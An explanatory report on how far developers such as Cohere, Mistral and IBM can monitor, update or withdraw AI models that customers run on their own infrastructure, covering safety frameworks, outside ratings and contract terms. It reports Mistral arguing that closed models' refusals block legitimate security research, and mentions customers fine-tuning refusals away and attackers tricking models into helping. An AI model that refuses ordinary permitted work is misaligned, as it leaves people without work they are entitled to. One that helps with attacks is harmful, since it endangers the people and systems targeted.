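# Developer Safety Oversight of AI Models Run on Customers' Own Infrastructure

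## What does a developer lose when the customer runs the model?

In private deployment, a customer obtains an AI model from its developer and runs it on infrastructure the customer controls, either on its own premises or in its own cloud account. Banks, hospitals and governments favour this because their data stays inside their own networks. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, mostly works this way. Mistral, in Paris, and IBM also offer private deployment. The usual alternative is hosted deployment, in which the developer runs the model on servers it manages and customers send requests to it.

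The difference is who holds the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Running a trained model to get an answer, called inference, takes much less hardware than training it. Cohere lists a single Nvidia B200 chip, or two of the older H100s, as enough to run a compressed version of Command A+, a language model with 218 billion weights released in May 2026. A customer that owns a server with these chips and has a usable copy of the weights can run the model without further help from Cohere.

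Cohere, Mistral and IBM promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks covering severe risks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding, testing and reducing serious risks from its models. These include catastrophic risks, which are risks of mass harm, for example from biological weapons, large cyberattacks or AI systems acting beyond human control. A developer can test a model before release wherever the model will later run, but what it can do after release depends on how it supplied the model.

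### Four ways to supply a model

Cohere's *Deployment Options* sets out the company's range, which is typical enough to serve as a map.

On its own platform, Cohere runs everything, and customers reach the models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. On a third-party cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Oracle's generative AI service, the cloud company hosts the model and answers the requests. In a virtual private cloud, an isolated part of a public cloud that one customer controls, the customer rents the machines and installs Cohere's software itself. The customer can also buy its own chips and servers and run the model on its premises. Those servers may be air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks.

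Only the virtual private cloud and the customer's own premises count as private deployment. Cohere's *Model Vault* gives each customer dedicated, isolated servers, and Cohere advertises it as having the security of private hosting, but it is hosted deployment because Cohere handles deployment, maintenance and updates. Even so, Cohere sees very little of what happens there. According to the 2026 release notes collected in Cohere's *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter*, Model Vault keeps no prompts or answers by default. In an encrypted version, which relies on confidential computing (hardware that encrypts memory against the machine's own operator), neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read them. A developer can therefore be unable to see how a model is used but still be able to replace it or turn it off.

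Wang (2025) reported for Reuters, in *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus*, that private deployment made up roughly 85% of Cohere's business, by the company's own account, with margins reaching 80%. Annualised revenue had then just passed $100 million, according to a person familiar with the matter. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* puts the figure at a reported $240 million later in 2025, based on an investor memo that CNBC obtained. If the 85% share held, private customers were by then paying Cohere about $200 million a year. The share may be slightly too high, since Cohere also addresses Model Vault buyers as private deployment customers in its marketing.

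The available figure for Mistral is less precise. TIME (2026) put its annualised revenue at $400 million early that year and described a business built on open models and on helping customers run them on their own infrastructure. VentureBeat reported that customers can also run inference on Mistral's hardware, so the $400 million is at best an upper limit on revenue from models that customers run themselves.

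### What a developer can do after release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give an early and still useful list of a developer's options in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They expect tests before release to miss some dangers. Some appear only once real users and other software interact with a model. Others arise later, when people work out how to get more from the same model, for instance by giving it tools or wrapping it in a program that lets it pursue a task over many steps. A developer therefore needs a way to notice trouble in a model already in use and a way to respond.

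The paper sorts the responses into restrictions on users, caps on how often they can call the model, limits on its capabilities or features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. It treats monitoring separately, as the stage that sets a response off. For the question of who runs the model, five powers matter most:

- seeing the requests that users send and the answers they get, so that software or staff can spot misuse;
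- filtering those requests and answers, for example by blocking an answer that looks like malware or a viral genome;
- suspending the account of a user or customer;
- updating the model, for instance with further training that steers it away from dangerous answers;
- withdrawing the model from everyone.

These powers depend on one another. O'Brien and his co-authors describe a user who works with a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer may respond at first by simply disabling the account. If the design has already circulated, that step has failed, but the developer can still restrict access to a short list of trusted customers while it retrains the model and tests the repair. Both responses require somebody to notice the user first. In the scheme, that person is usually on the developer's staff and works from logs, automated alerts, user reports or the news.

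In the paper, all of this depends on the developer, or some other party upstream of the user, controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommended that developers keep that control. Where a partner company holds the weights, they wanted developers to require the partner to comply with any correction the developer decides on. The developer would then rely on the partner's promise instead of its own technical ability to make the correction. In the third quarter of 2024, about a year after the paper came out, Cohere made private deployment the centre of its strategy.

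### What survives under each form of supply

Cohere's published data rules for business customers depend on where the model runs. On its own platform, the company logs prompts and answers and monitors them for breaches of its usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. It deletes the logs after 30 days unless the law or a contract requires otherwise or it has flagged the usage as a possible breach. Its safety and security teams may read flagged material. Cohere receives no prompts, answers or log data from third-party clouds or private deployments.

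If the commercial agreement provides for it, the developer may still receive what it calls usage data from customers. This data covers how often and how long customers use the service, which features they use, and how many tokens (fragments of text) they send in. The developer could see a sudden jump in activity from these figures, but not what the activity was.

For each form of supply, the table shows what the developer can do directly under each of the five powers. Where someone else holds a power, the entry names them.

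| Developer's power | Cohere's own platform | Third-party cloud platform | Customer's virtual private cloud | Customer's own premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See requests and answers | Yes, except under zero data retention | No; the cloud company may screen them | No; only the customer can | No; only the customer can |
| Filter them | Yes | No; the cloud company can | No; the customer can | No; the customer can |
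| Suspend an account | Yes | No; the cloud company can | No; Cohere can only refuse new downloads | No; Cohere can only refuse new downloads |
| Update the model | Yes | Through the cloud company | Only if the customer installs the new version | Only if the customer installs it, by hand where the system is air-gapped |
| Withdraw the model | Yes; requests then fail | Through the cloud company | No; the installed copy stays | No; the installed copy stays |

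The exception in the first cell, zero data retention, is sizeable. Under this arrangement, the developer promises not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Cohere acknowledges that it cannot monitor such customers for misuse "in the same way", and it grants the arrangement only to enterprise customers who make additional commitments about their usage. It also suggests that customers with sensitive data consider a third-party cloud or a private deployment instead, where Cohere would see even less.

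On third-party clouds, the developer's powers mostly pass to the cloud company. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes automated checks for breaches of Amazon's terms or the model developer's. AWS may ask a customer to explain its use, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply. The developer has no role in this process. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that the models run in accounts that their developers cannot enter. The cloud company also controls withdrawal. Oracle's *Model Retirement Dates (Dedicated Mode)* lists Oracle's own end dates for Cohere's models, with some due to stay at least six months after a replacement appears. That timetable is reasonable for retiring an old product but slow for recalling a dangerous model, though nothing in it rules out an emergency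 removal.

In private deployment there is no such intermediary, and the reason lies in what the customer receives. Once the contract is signed, Cohere's *Private deployments* promises, the company sends every component the customer needs, and setup typically takes less than a day. In practice, as Cohere's *Private Deployment* explains, the customer gets a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages that bundle a program with the other software it needs. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* names the main parts:

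- endpoints, the addresses to which the customer's other programs send their requests;
- the models themselves;
- a serving framework that handles the requests;
- a framework for fine-tuning, further training that changes how an existing model behaves.

The licence key controls the download. According to Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, the customer uses the key to download the containers from an online registry and can then copy them "anywhere you want", including into an air-gapped system. The customer's machines then don't need network access to run the model. If Cohere cancelled the key, the customer could not download anything new, but Cohere could not stop existing copies from running unless it had built an expiry date into the software.

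Cohere's *Deprecations* records that in September 2025 the company ended fine-tuning on its hosted platform and cut off access to models that customers had already fine-tuned. In April 2026 it shut down five older models there, and requests to them now fail. These were product decisions rather than safety measures, but they show how much control a developer has over models on its own servers. A customer with an old model in containers on its own infrastructure could keep running and fine-tuning it.

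Some protection remains because the weights retain the effects of the developer's safety training. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for a pathogen design, the customer's copy will tend to refuse them too. But the developer cannot see when the model fails to refuse, and further training by the customer can remove the refusals, on purpose or by accident.

### One request, four outcomes

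Suppose a bank employee asks the bank's internal assistant, which runs on a Cohere model, to help write code to cripple a national payments network, and the model does not refuse.

If the assistant uses Cohere's own platform, Cohere's monitoring has a fair chance of flagging the request. Its staff may then read the conversation and keep it past the usual 30 days, though under zero data retention there would be no stored conversation to read. Cohere would find it harder to act, because its customer is the bank and its logs record an organisation's ID, which may not identify the person typing. O'Brien and his co-authors warn that people who use an application built on a model are harder to identify than the paying customer, and that finding them requires identity checks and data-sharing. Cohere can therefore suspend the whole bank, which would cut off thousands of innocent users, or ask the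 bank to find the employee.

If the bank uses the same model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's automated checks might catch the request. AWS would then email the address on the bank's account and could suspend access. For certain OpenAI and Anthropic models, AWS stores some or all traffic for up to 30 days so that it can search for abuse afterwards. Cohere's models are not among them, so an employee who spreads the project over many harmless-looking questions would presumably be harder to catch. Cohere would find out only if AWS or the bank told it.

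In the bank's virtual private cloud, only the bank can read the request. The cloud company that rents out the machines can still turn them off. O'Brien and his co-authors see cloud companies as a second point of oversight because these companies know who rents the chips and for how long, and can enforce a shutdown. But someone has to tell them when there is a reason to do so, because a request for attack code and a request to summarise a loan file look much the same on a bill for chip-hours.

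When the model runs on the bank's own premises, even that outside party isn't there to notice. The bank's security staff might notice if the bank logs prompts and somebody reviews them. If the bank keeps no logs, or if the employee administers the system, perhaps nobody would.

Now suppose the bank does catch the employee. It knows the employee's name and job, and it can end that person's access within minutes, faster and more precisely than Cohere could from outside. For a single known offender inside a well-run bank, private deployment may lose little. The larger loss is what other customers could have learned from the episode. On its own platform, Cohere pools flagged prompts, with customer identifiers removed, to check how well its models detect safety problems. A trick that defeated the model inside one private customer's network would probably work on every other customer's copy, and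 Cohere may never hear of it. If it did, it could repair the model on its own platform directly, but each private customer would have to install the repair.

### How private deployment differs from open weights

To the developer, a privately deployed model can look much like an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. In both cases the developer sees no requests and cannot recall the copies. But the developer knows who the private customer is and chose to sell to them. It can also hold the customer to a usage policy by contract and decline to supply the next version. With open weights, the developer may not know who has the model. O'Brien and his co-authors excluded open models from their scheme because they thought the restrictions they proposed would be largely unenforceable there.

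A business that gets Command A+ from Cohere accepts a commercial agreement that includes the usage policy. Anyone can also download the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. Cohere (2026) recommended this open version for virtual private clouds, on-premises servers and air-gapped systems when it announced the release, and listed "no licensing restrictions" as one of its advantages.

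Making a model's weights available to download weakens the contract as a means of oversight. If Cohere refused to serve a customer it distrusted, the customer could download the same weights anyway. A private contract gives the developer leverage only over models, updates and support that the customer cannot get for free. Cohere still holds back some models, such as Rerank 5, which sorts search results by relevance, and directs companies that want a private copy to its sales team. But companies don't need to contact sales to get Command A+, which Cohere describes as the strongest model in its Command family at carrying out tasks on its own.

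## What do Cohere, Mistral and IBM promise about models they do not host?

Developers can still make promises about models they cannot see or withdraw. The UK government named Cohere, Mistral and IBM among the first 16 companies to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

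### The Seoul commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a public archive's copy of the commitments, does not distinguish between models that a developer hosts and models that customers run. A company can keep only some of the commitments without seeing how customers use a model.

Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to assess whether a model has crossed or is approaching one. They may define a threshold by the model's abilities, the safeguards around it, the setting in which it runs or an estimate of the overall risk. In private deployment, this choice affects whether the developer needs information from the customer. Many developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A developer can check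 these without customer data by testing its own copy, for instance by measuring how often the model breaks into test systems. If the threshold depends on safeguards or setting, the developer needs facts that only the customer has, such as which filters are running and which other systems the model can reach. Even a capability test can mislead, because a customer may fine-tune the model on specialist data or give it new tools, and the developer will not learn how much more the model can then do.

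Companies agreed to explain what mitigations they would use to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing how a system behaves and securing unreleased weights. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before it ships the weights, so it can keep that part of the promise even when customers run the model themselves. But signatories also agreed to keep monitoring whether their mitigations are adequate, which is much harder. A developer can repeat its tests to check whether its own copy still refuses, but it cannot find out whether a customer's fine-tuning removed the refusals or an employee discovered a way round them.

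The example about weights is also hard to apply to private deployment. Weights that a bank holds under a confidentiality clause are not public, but the developer no longer guards them. The text does not make clear whether they still count as "unreleased".

In the extreme, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. A developer can keep this promise without seeing how customers use the model, because it decides before releasing the weights. The promise also matters most in private deployment, because a company that hosts its model can release it cautiously, watch what happens and withdraw it if the decision was wrong, while one that ships the weights has to be right beforehand. If a model were found to exceed a threshold after release, the commitments would bar the developer from deploying it further unless it could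 bring the remaining risk back below it. Cohere could comply by refusing new downloads, but installed copies would keep running.

The commitments apply only to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Cohere and IBM build smaller models than the leading laboratories do, so under this definition they could argue that the commitments require very little of them, although that would be an odd argument from companies that chose to sign.

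Cohere and IBM, but not Mistral, also signed Canada's September 2023 voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI. Unlike the Seoul text, the code divides responsibilities between the companies that develop a system and those that manage its operation. The manager should monitor the system for harmful uses, and then inform the developer or impose controls. The developer should keep a database of reported incidents and provide updates. A bank running Cohere's model on its own servers would be the manager, and its reports would let Cohere warn other customers about a trick that had already worked against the model. But the code does not require such reports from a bank that has not signed it.

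### Cohere's framework

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then. Cohere was among the twelve, but Mistral and IBM were not.

Cohere (2025) released its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* on 11 February 2025, the week of the Paris summit, and presented it as part of its Seoul commitments. In the announcement, Cohere said it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical problems that businesses and governments already face. In early December 2026, Cohere still described version 1.0 on its website as the first published version, so it appears to be in force.

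Cohere says that where it has "direct visibility" into how people use its models, it monitors for malicious prompts and revokes the access of accounts that abuse the system. It says it works to ensure that customers using private deployments or third-party clouds "understand and recognize their responsibility for implementing appropriate monitoring controls".

The second sentence commits Cohere to making customers aware of a duty, but not to checking that they carry it out. The framework sets no minimum for "appropriate" controls and has no provision for customers to report what their monitoring finds. Cohere does offer guides on security and safety, and will help with additional tests when a customer asks. That help could be useful, but a careless customer need not ask for it. The framework also lists unexpected patterns of use among the main risks after deployment, but in a private deployment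 only the customer can notice them.

Cohere promises much more about security. Before a significant release, an outside firm tries to break into the containers that hold the models. Cohere updates the containers with security fixes, and supplies repaired ones when customers find vulnerabilities. These promises suit private deployment well, because every customer gets the same container and has a strong reason to report flaws that expose its own data. A customer has much less reason to report that an employee used the model to attack someone else, and may prefer to keep it secret.

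#### Why Cohere rates malicious use as unlikely

The framework assesses each harm in the setting where a business would use the model. It gives four examples, which Cohere calls illustrative.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A hiring manager summarises CVs stored in a virtual private cloud | High | High |
| Insecure code | A programmer generates code to manage company data on the company's own premises | Medium to high | Medium to high |
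| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for stories about abuse | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user asks for code that could spread malware | Low | High to very high |

Cohere attributes both low ratings to the controls that enterprises typically place on how staff use company systems. This reasoning has some merit, because employees usually log in under their own names and could lose their jobs over misuse, while a stranger using a public chatbot may face neither constraint. Cohere also acknowledges that the same model would carry a different risk in a consumer chatbot.

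However, the low ratings depend on controls that Cohere cannot inspect. If a customer keeps no logs, Cohere's estimate for that customer is wrong, and Cohere cannot correct it. The framework also cites no evidence on whether enterprise controls generally work against a determined employee.

A low likelihood of misuse is also less reassuring when the harm would be very severe and the developer has many customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 1,000 independent customers has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a serious malicious use that its controls miss. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A rating for a typical enterprise therefore cannot establish how much risk the developer creates by supplying all of them.

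Cohere's 2025 argument from enterprise controls also depends on the model staying inside enterprises. Since May 2026, anyone has been able to run Command A+ without an employer, an IT department or an acceptable-use policy. The likelihood of malicious use for that model needs an assessment closer to the one for a public chatbot, except that Cohere cannot suspend these users' accounts as a chatbot company can.

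#### The test for launching a model

Cohere considers a model safe to launch when its tests show no significant regression from the versions it launched earlier, a standard the framework calls the company's "bright line". The chief executive delegates the final decision to Cohere's chief scientist.

Cohere can apply this test without knowing how customers use its models, so private deployment does not weaken it. However, the comparison can miss an increase in danger. Suppose an old model and its successor each comply with 2% of requests for attack code, but the old model's code seldom works and the new model's code usually does. The new model could pass even though it is clearly more dangerous, because the rate of refusal has not fallen and general performance has risen. Scoring how useful the harmful answers were would catch the difference, but the framework does not require it.

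The Seoul text called for a point at which severe risk becomes intolerable. Requiring a new model to be no more dangerous than the previous one does not set that point, because if the previous model was already too dangerous to hand over, an equally dangerous successor would still pass.

#### Why there are no catastrophic-risk thresholds

Cohere deliberately left out these thresholds. Its framework describes the approach other developers take, in which a model becomes unacceptable once it can, for example, help with biological weapons or conduct autonomous research. Cohere objects that research on such dangers is immature. It says studies of biological risk mainly cover access to information, leave out the other steps needed for an attack, and do not systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable,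 or observable today".

The complaint about biology is still partly justified. The most direct evidence would come from uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found that none had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed. But immature evidence also makes it hard to rule out a danger. A developer that can recall its model may reasonably wait for better studies, but Cohere's private customers will still have their copies when those studies are published.

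By mid-2026, Cohere's objection had become less convincing for cyberattacks because the danger could be measured. According to the same index, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks, some for $50 a run or less. Cohere's models may be far less capable, and outsiders could see by how much if Cohere published a threshold along with its test results.

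Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, regards cyber offence as a present danger. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay that Cohere published on 13 September 2026, he warned that it "is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". He wrote that Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where a failure could spread well beyond one user. His warning is hard to reconcile with Cohere's framework, which rates malware as a low-likelihood risk and sets no threshold for a model's ability to attack computer systems.

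The essay mainly criticises the large American laboratories. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them for everyone, an arrangement the essay calls a cartel. It cites the credit rating agencies as a warning. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms as official rating agencies and published no criteria for competitors to join them. Securities issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

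This is a good argument against closed groups of evaluators and against letting companies pay for their own grades. It does little to defend the present arrangement at Cohere, where the company's own chief scientist decides whether its models are ready. Gomez also has a commercial interest. A rule requiring developers to monitor how customers use their models would cost relatively little for a company that hosts everything, but it could be ruinous for one that does most of its business in private deployment. That interest does not refute the argument, and the large laboratories have interests of their own. But even if independent scientists wrote the rules, they would still have to decide who monitors a model on a customer's premises.

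### Mistral's promises

By 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the Seoul deadline, the Future of Life Institute had found no published safety framework from Mistral.

Mistral has made narrower commitments. Its *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to following principles against child sexual abuse when it develops, deploys and maintains its models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has argued that businesses need systems to contain AI agents, which are programs that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. According to Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, Mensch said that Mistral gives the businesses it works with systems for monitoring their agents. According to the same interview, Mensch dismissed the American debate on AI safety as cover for competitors' negligence, and Mistral had no plans to slow down.

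Supplying monitoring software gives customers more practical help than telling them that monitoring is their responsibility. The software helps most when the customer wants to know what its agents are doing, but a customer that is misusing the model can leave the software off.

The documents that accompany Mistral's models leave much of the remaining safety work to whoever runs them. ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, an entry in an independent tracker of company terms, reports that the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5 gives deployers "primary responsibility" for safety controls specific to their use, though the tracker warns that its wording may be a paraphrase. Chipmaker Nvidia also distributes Mistral Large 3, and its page for the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, advises anyone building it into a larger system to test it with data from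 the intended use. The page lists details of the training and testing data as undisclosed. A hospital can test how the model handles its patient records, but without those details it would struggle to judge which dangerous subjects the training data covered.

#### Mistral Large 4

Mistral gives customers the most responsibility with its largest model, Large 4. When it announced the model on 6 October 2026, it presented customers' independence as a benefit, especially in cybersecurity. It said open weights and self-deployment would let organisations do advanced security work "under their own policies". It also argued that a developer's refusals can block legitimate research, and that losing access to a model during an incident can itself be a security risk.

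The announcement describes a test in which a model has to recreate a real security flaw in open-source code and then write the fix. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral argues that defenders often need to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that attackers already trick the closed models into helping them.

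Defenders need to reproduce vulnerabilities in order to patch them, but reproducing a vulnerability is also an early step in exploiting it. Once the weights are public, Mistral cannot restrict the model to defenders, so the test result can be read as a measure of how useful the model is to either side. A framework with capability thresholds would require Mistral to decide how high such a score could go before open release became unacceptable.

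Before releasing the weights, Mistral had cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities red-team the model, meaning that they tried to make it misbehave in realistic settings. These testers received a version with less moderation and expanded cyber abilities. Mistral evidently thought it should control who used this version. But the announcement already promised the weights by the end of the month and did not make their release conditional on the test results. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release on 29 October, about three weeks after the announcement. Anyone with enough hardware could then begin training the remaining refusals out of a copy.

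Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers with access to confidential weights to protect them and notify Mistral immediately of any leak. These duties protect Mistral's own property, but they show that a private customer can accept a duty to report to the developer. Canada's code applies the same idea to harmful use.

### IBM and the European code

IBM was not on METR's December 2025 list, so it had missed the Seoul deadline by at least ten months. The list is now a year old, and IBM may have published a framework since.

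Like Cohere, IBM releases language models under the Apache 2.0 licence. In the model cards for its Granite 3 family, IBM warns that the models may produce unsafe answers and urges users to test and tune them for safety on their own tasks. This is sensible advice for a company building a customer-service assistant, but it does not protect against users who want unsafe answers, since they will not run the tests.

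IBM and Mistral both signed the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This could matter more than the missing public frameworks. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that companies must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model by the time they release it. A company could therefore have filed a framework that the public has never seen. Neither IBM nor Mistral appears to have published such a report.

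The code's safety chapter may not apply to every model these companies release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* describes it as covering only models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable ones. Mistral's legal website classifies Large 3 only as a "General Purpose AI Model". If that label reflects Mistral's legal position, the company does not consider the chapter applicable to Large 3. That position would be harder to defend for Large 4, which is bigger and, according to Mistral, its most capable model to date.

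### How outside assessors rate the three companies

No single assessment covers all three companies, and each measures something different.

The *AI Safety Index* covers Mistral but leaves out Cohere and IBM, because it focuses on companies with the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area scores.

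Mistral came last of the nine companies in the index, with an F (0.33 points). Anthropic came first, with a C+ (2.66 points). Mistral received an F in every area except information sharing, where it got a D-. The index describes Mistral as building defence applications while disclaiming responsibility for how others deploy them.

Part of this result may reflect Mistral's limited disclosure more than its practices. Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice using public information. But the index also draws on tests of the models themselves, in which Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies. These test results are probably the most worrying part of the grade for private deployment, because a model that is weak at refusing harmful requests leaves the customer with more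 safety work to do.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which do publish frameworks, had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Mistral breached its Seoul commitment by not publishing a framework, but having one would not by itself guarantee restraint.

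Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much a company discloses. It lists 100 facts about a model and its development and awards a point for each one disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which assesses Mistral Medium 3, gives the company no points for the first 26, covering training data, computing power and energy. Mistral's stated policy is not to discuss its training datasets. In the 2025 edition, Mistral scored 18 out of 100 overall and IBM scored 95, the highest of any company. Cohere was not included.

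A customer choosing IBM's model can learn a great deal about how IBM built it, which should help the customer judge what to test. But the customer cannot tell from IBM's score how dangerous the model would have to be for IBM to decline to supply it, because the index measures openness, not whether safeguards are adequate.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates published frameworks, has the closest thing to a common standard for them, and the Future of Life Institute has borrowed its criteria. One criterion is whether a company turns its general tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. Cohere would presumably score poorly on it because it has rejected thresholds for catastrophic risk in principle. It might score better on identifying risks, since its framework is specific about the business harms it does address.

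These assessments were not designed with private deployment in mind. Of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators, the most relevant is whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling a model's safeguards. None specifically covers whether a developer checks that customers running its models have any monitoring.

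## What do the contracts require, and can the developer enforce them?

A developer that cannot watch a model in use has to rely mainly on its contract with the customer to control how the model is used. Cohere, Mistral and IBM all publish standard terms for models that customers run themselves. Large banks and ministries often negotiate their own agreements, which stay private and may be stricter or looser than the standard terms.

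Cohere's fullest public document is a licence dated 20 July 2026 for customers that buy through a reseller and install the software on their premises or in a private cloud. Companies that buy directly from Cohere may have different terms. Mistral AI (2026) put its terms for customers that buy directly into effect in March, and it has a separate set for those that buy through a reseller or cloud company. IBM (2025), the licence for watsonx Orchestrate On-Prem, is a useful example of IBM's terms. The product is software for building AI agents and comes with IBM's model platform, watsonx.ai. Its licence adds rules about AI to the *International Program License Agreement*, the base licence for IBM's software.

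| Term | Cohere, through a reseller | Mistral, on the customer's infrastructure | IBM, watsonx Orchestrate On-Prem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Long list, including weapons production and hacking | Illegal uses; Mistral's usage policy does not apply | Short list, including malware and mass surveillance |
| Monitoring for misuse | No stated duty | No stated duty | No stated duty; logging is a condition of IBM's cover against infringement claims |
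| Reporting misuse | A request to notify Cohere | Serious incidents within 48 hours, for models with systemic risk | No stated duty |
| Reporting leaked weights | No specific duty | Immediately | No specific duty |
| Audit by the developer | On 10 days' notice | Once a year, on 10 business days' notice (30 through a reseller) | On "reasonable notice" |
| Fine-tuning | Unclear; customers may not modify the product without permission | Allowed under the reseller terms | Allowed |
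| The customer's own users | Staff and contractors only; the customer must not permit breaches | The customer answers for them | The customer must ensure that they comply |
| Suspension | After a breach of the use restrictions | Reseller terms: after a breach, or if use could harm anyone | Not mentioned; IBM can terminate |
| Time to correct a breach | 14 days | Reseller terms: 30 days | "Reasonable opportunity" |
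| Deletion at the end | Within 5 days; certificate if Cohere asks | Reseller terms: within 7 days, with a certificate | "Promptly"; no certificate mentioned |

### Forbidden uses

Cohere's licence binds private customers to its usage policy, which forbids any activity related to producing or selling weapons, breaking into computer systems, or creating viruses or other damaging code. The policy also forbids activities in which the use or failure of Cohere's products could reasonably be expected to cause death or severe damage to property or the environment. That wording would cover both a terrorist planning an attack and a hospital relying on the model to set drug doses.

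Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids content related to weapons development, military activity and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things, but it doesn't apply to open models or to models on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. ConductAtlas' *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments* recorded the same exclusion in July 2026. Applying the policy everywhere would be hard to reconcile with Mistral's defence business. Mistral could have solved that problem by exempting only approved military customers, but it exempted everyone who runs a model privately.

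Mistral's terms for customer infrastructure require anyone using an audio model to obey the usage policy, even though the policy's own wording excludes models run there. The same clause lists forbidden uses of audio models, such as impersonating people and cloning voices without consent, so customers have clearer instructions about voice cloning than about weapons design.

Mistral's reseller terms forbid illegal uses, and designing a biological weapon is a serious crime almost everywhere, so the terms already cover that case. But a usage policy is useful to a developer mainly in less obvious cases. Cohere's policy lets it object to a customer's weapons work without first showing that the work broke a law. Mistral would have to establish illegality or rely on the general clause in its reseller terms that allows suspension if continued use could cause "risk or harm" to anyone. That clause is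 broad enough to cover a catastrophic threat, but it doesn't specify how Mistral would learn of one.

IBM's list for Orchestrate prohibits mass surveillance, deceptive impersonation, fully automated decisions that put lives at risk, and the intentional creation of malware. It does not mention weapons, but it forbids illegal uses. IBM's base licence also bars any use in which failure of the program could lead to death or serious injury. That term protects against accidents, so IBM would need to rely on the list's malware clause against an attacker whose malware works as intended.

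None of the three lists mentions biological or chemical weapons, or sets a special rule for events that could kill many people. Cohere's general bans would cover most such misuse, and the law would cover most of the rest. The developer would usually have grounds to end the contract of a customer who misused a model this way, but would have difficulty finding out about the misuse.

### What customers have to monitor and report

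Cohere said in its safety framework that it worked to make private customers understand their responsibility for monitoring. The licence makes the customer solely responsible for securing its own environment and for deciding whether the model's answers are accurate and appropriate, including when a person should review them, but it does not require the customer to monitor use. A customer could meet both obligations without checking whether its staff were using the model to attack someone else.

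Cohere's usage policy asks anyone who becomes aware of a violation to notify the company immediately. The wording is "please notify us", so a customer who stayed silent would probably not be in breach. The policy also asks companies that build applications on Cohere's models to hold their own users to similar restrictions on use, but this request does not require anyone to report violations to those companies or to Cohere.

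Under Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), a customer's duties depend on where the model runs. A customer using a model on Mistral's servers must promptly report any content it finds that violates the usage policy, incites terrorism or constitutes child sexual abuse material. Mistral may also monitor that use automatically. The terms for models run on customers' own infrastructure contain neither provision, so those customers have no general duty to report misuse, even though Mistral cannot see it directly.

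Customers do have to report leaked weights, and the notice must state when the leak happened, which model it affected, how serious it was and what the customer is doing about it. Mistral can also require further steps at the customer's expense.

#### The clauses on systemic risk

Mistral's terms come closest to addressing catastrophic misuse in a part about compliance with AI laws, which also applies to privately deployed models. It has special rules for any model that Mistral classifies as having systemic risk under EU law:

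- On request, the customer must give Mistral reasonable information about the risks and cooperate in reducing them.
- The customer must report a serious incident to Mistral within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, so that Mistral can inform the authorities.
- Mistral may withdraw the model if it reasonably determines that a systemic risk has become unacceptable. It must normally give reasonable notice and try to offer a replacement.

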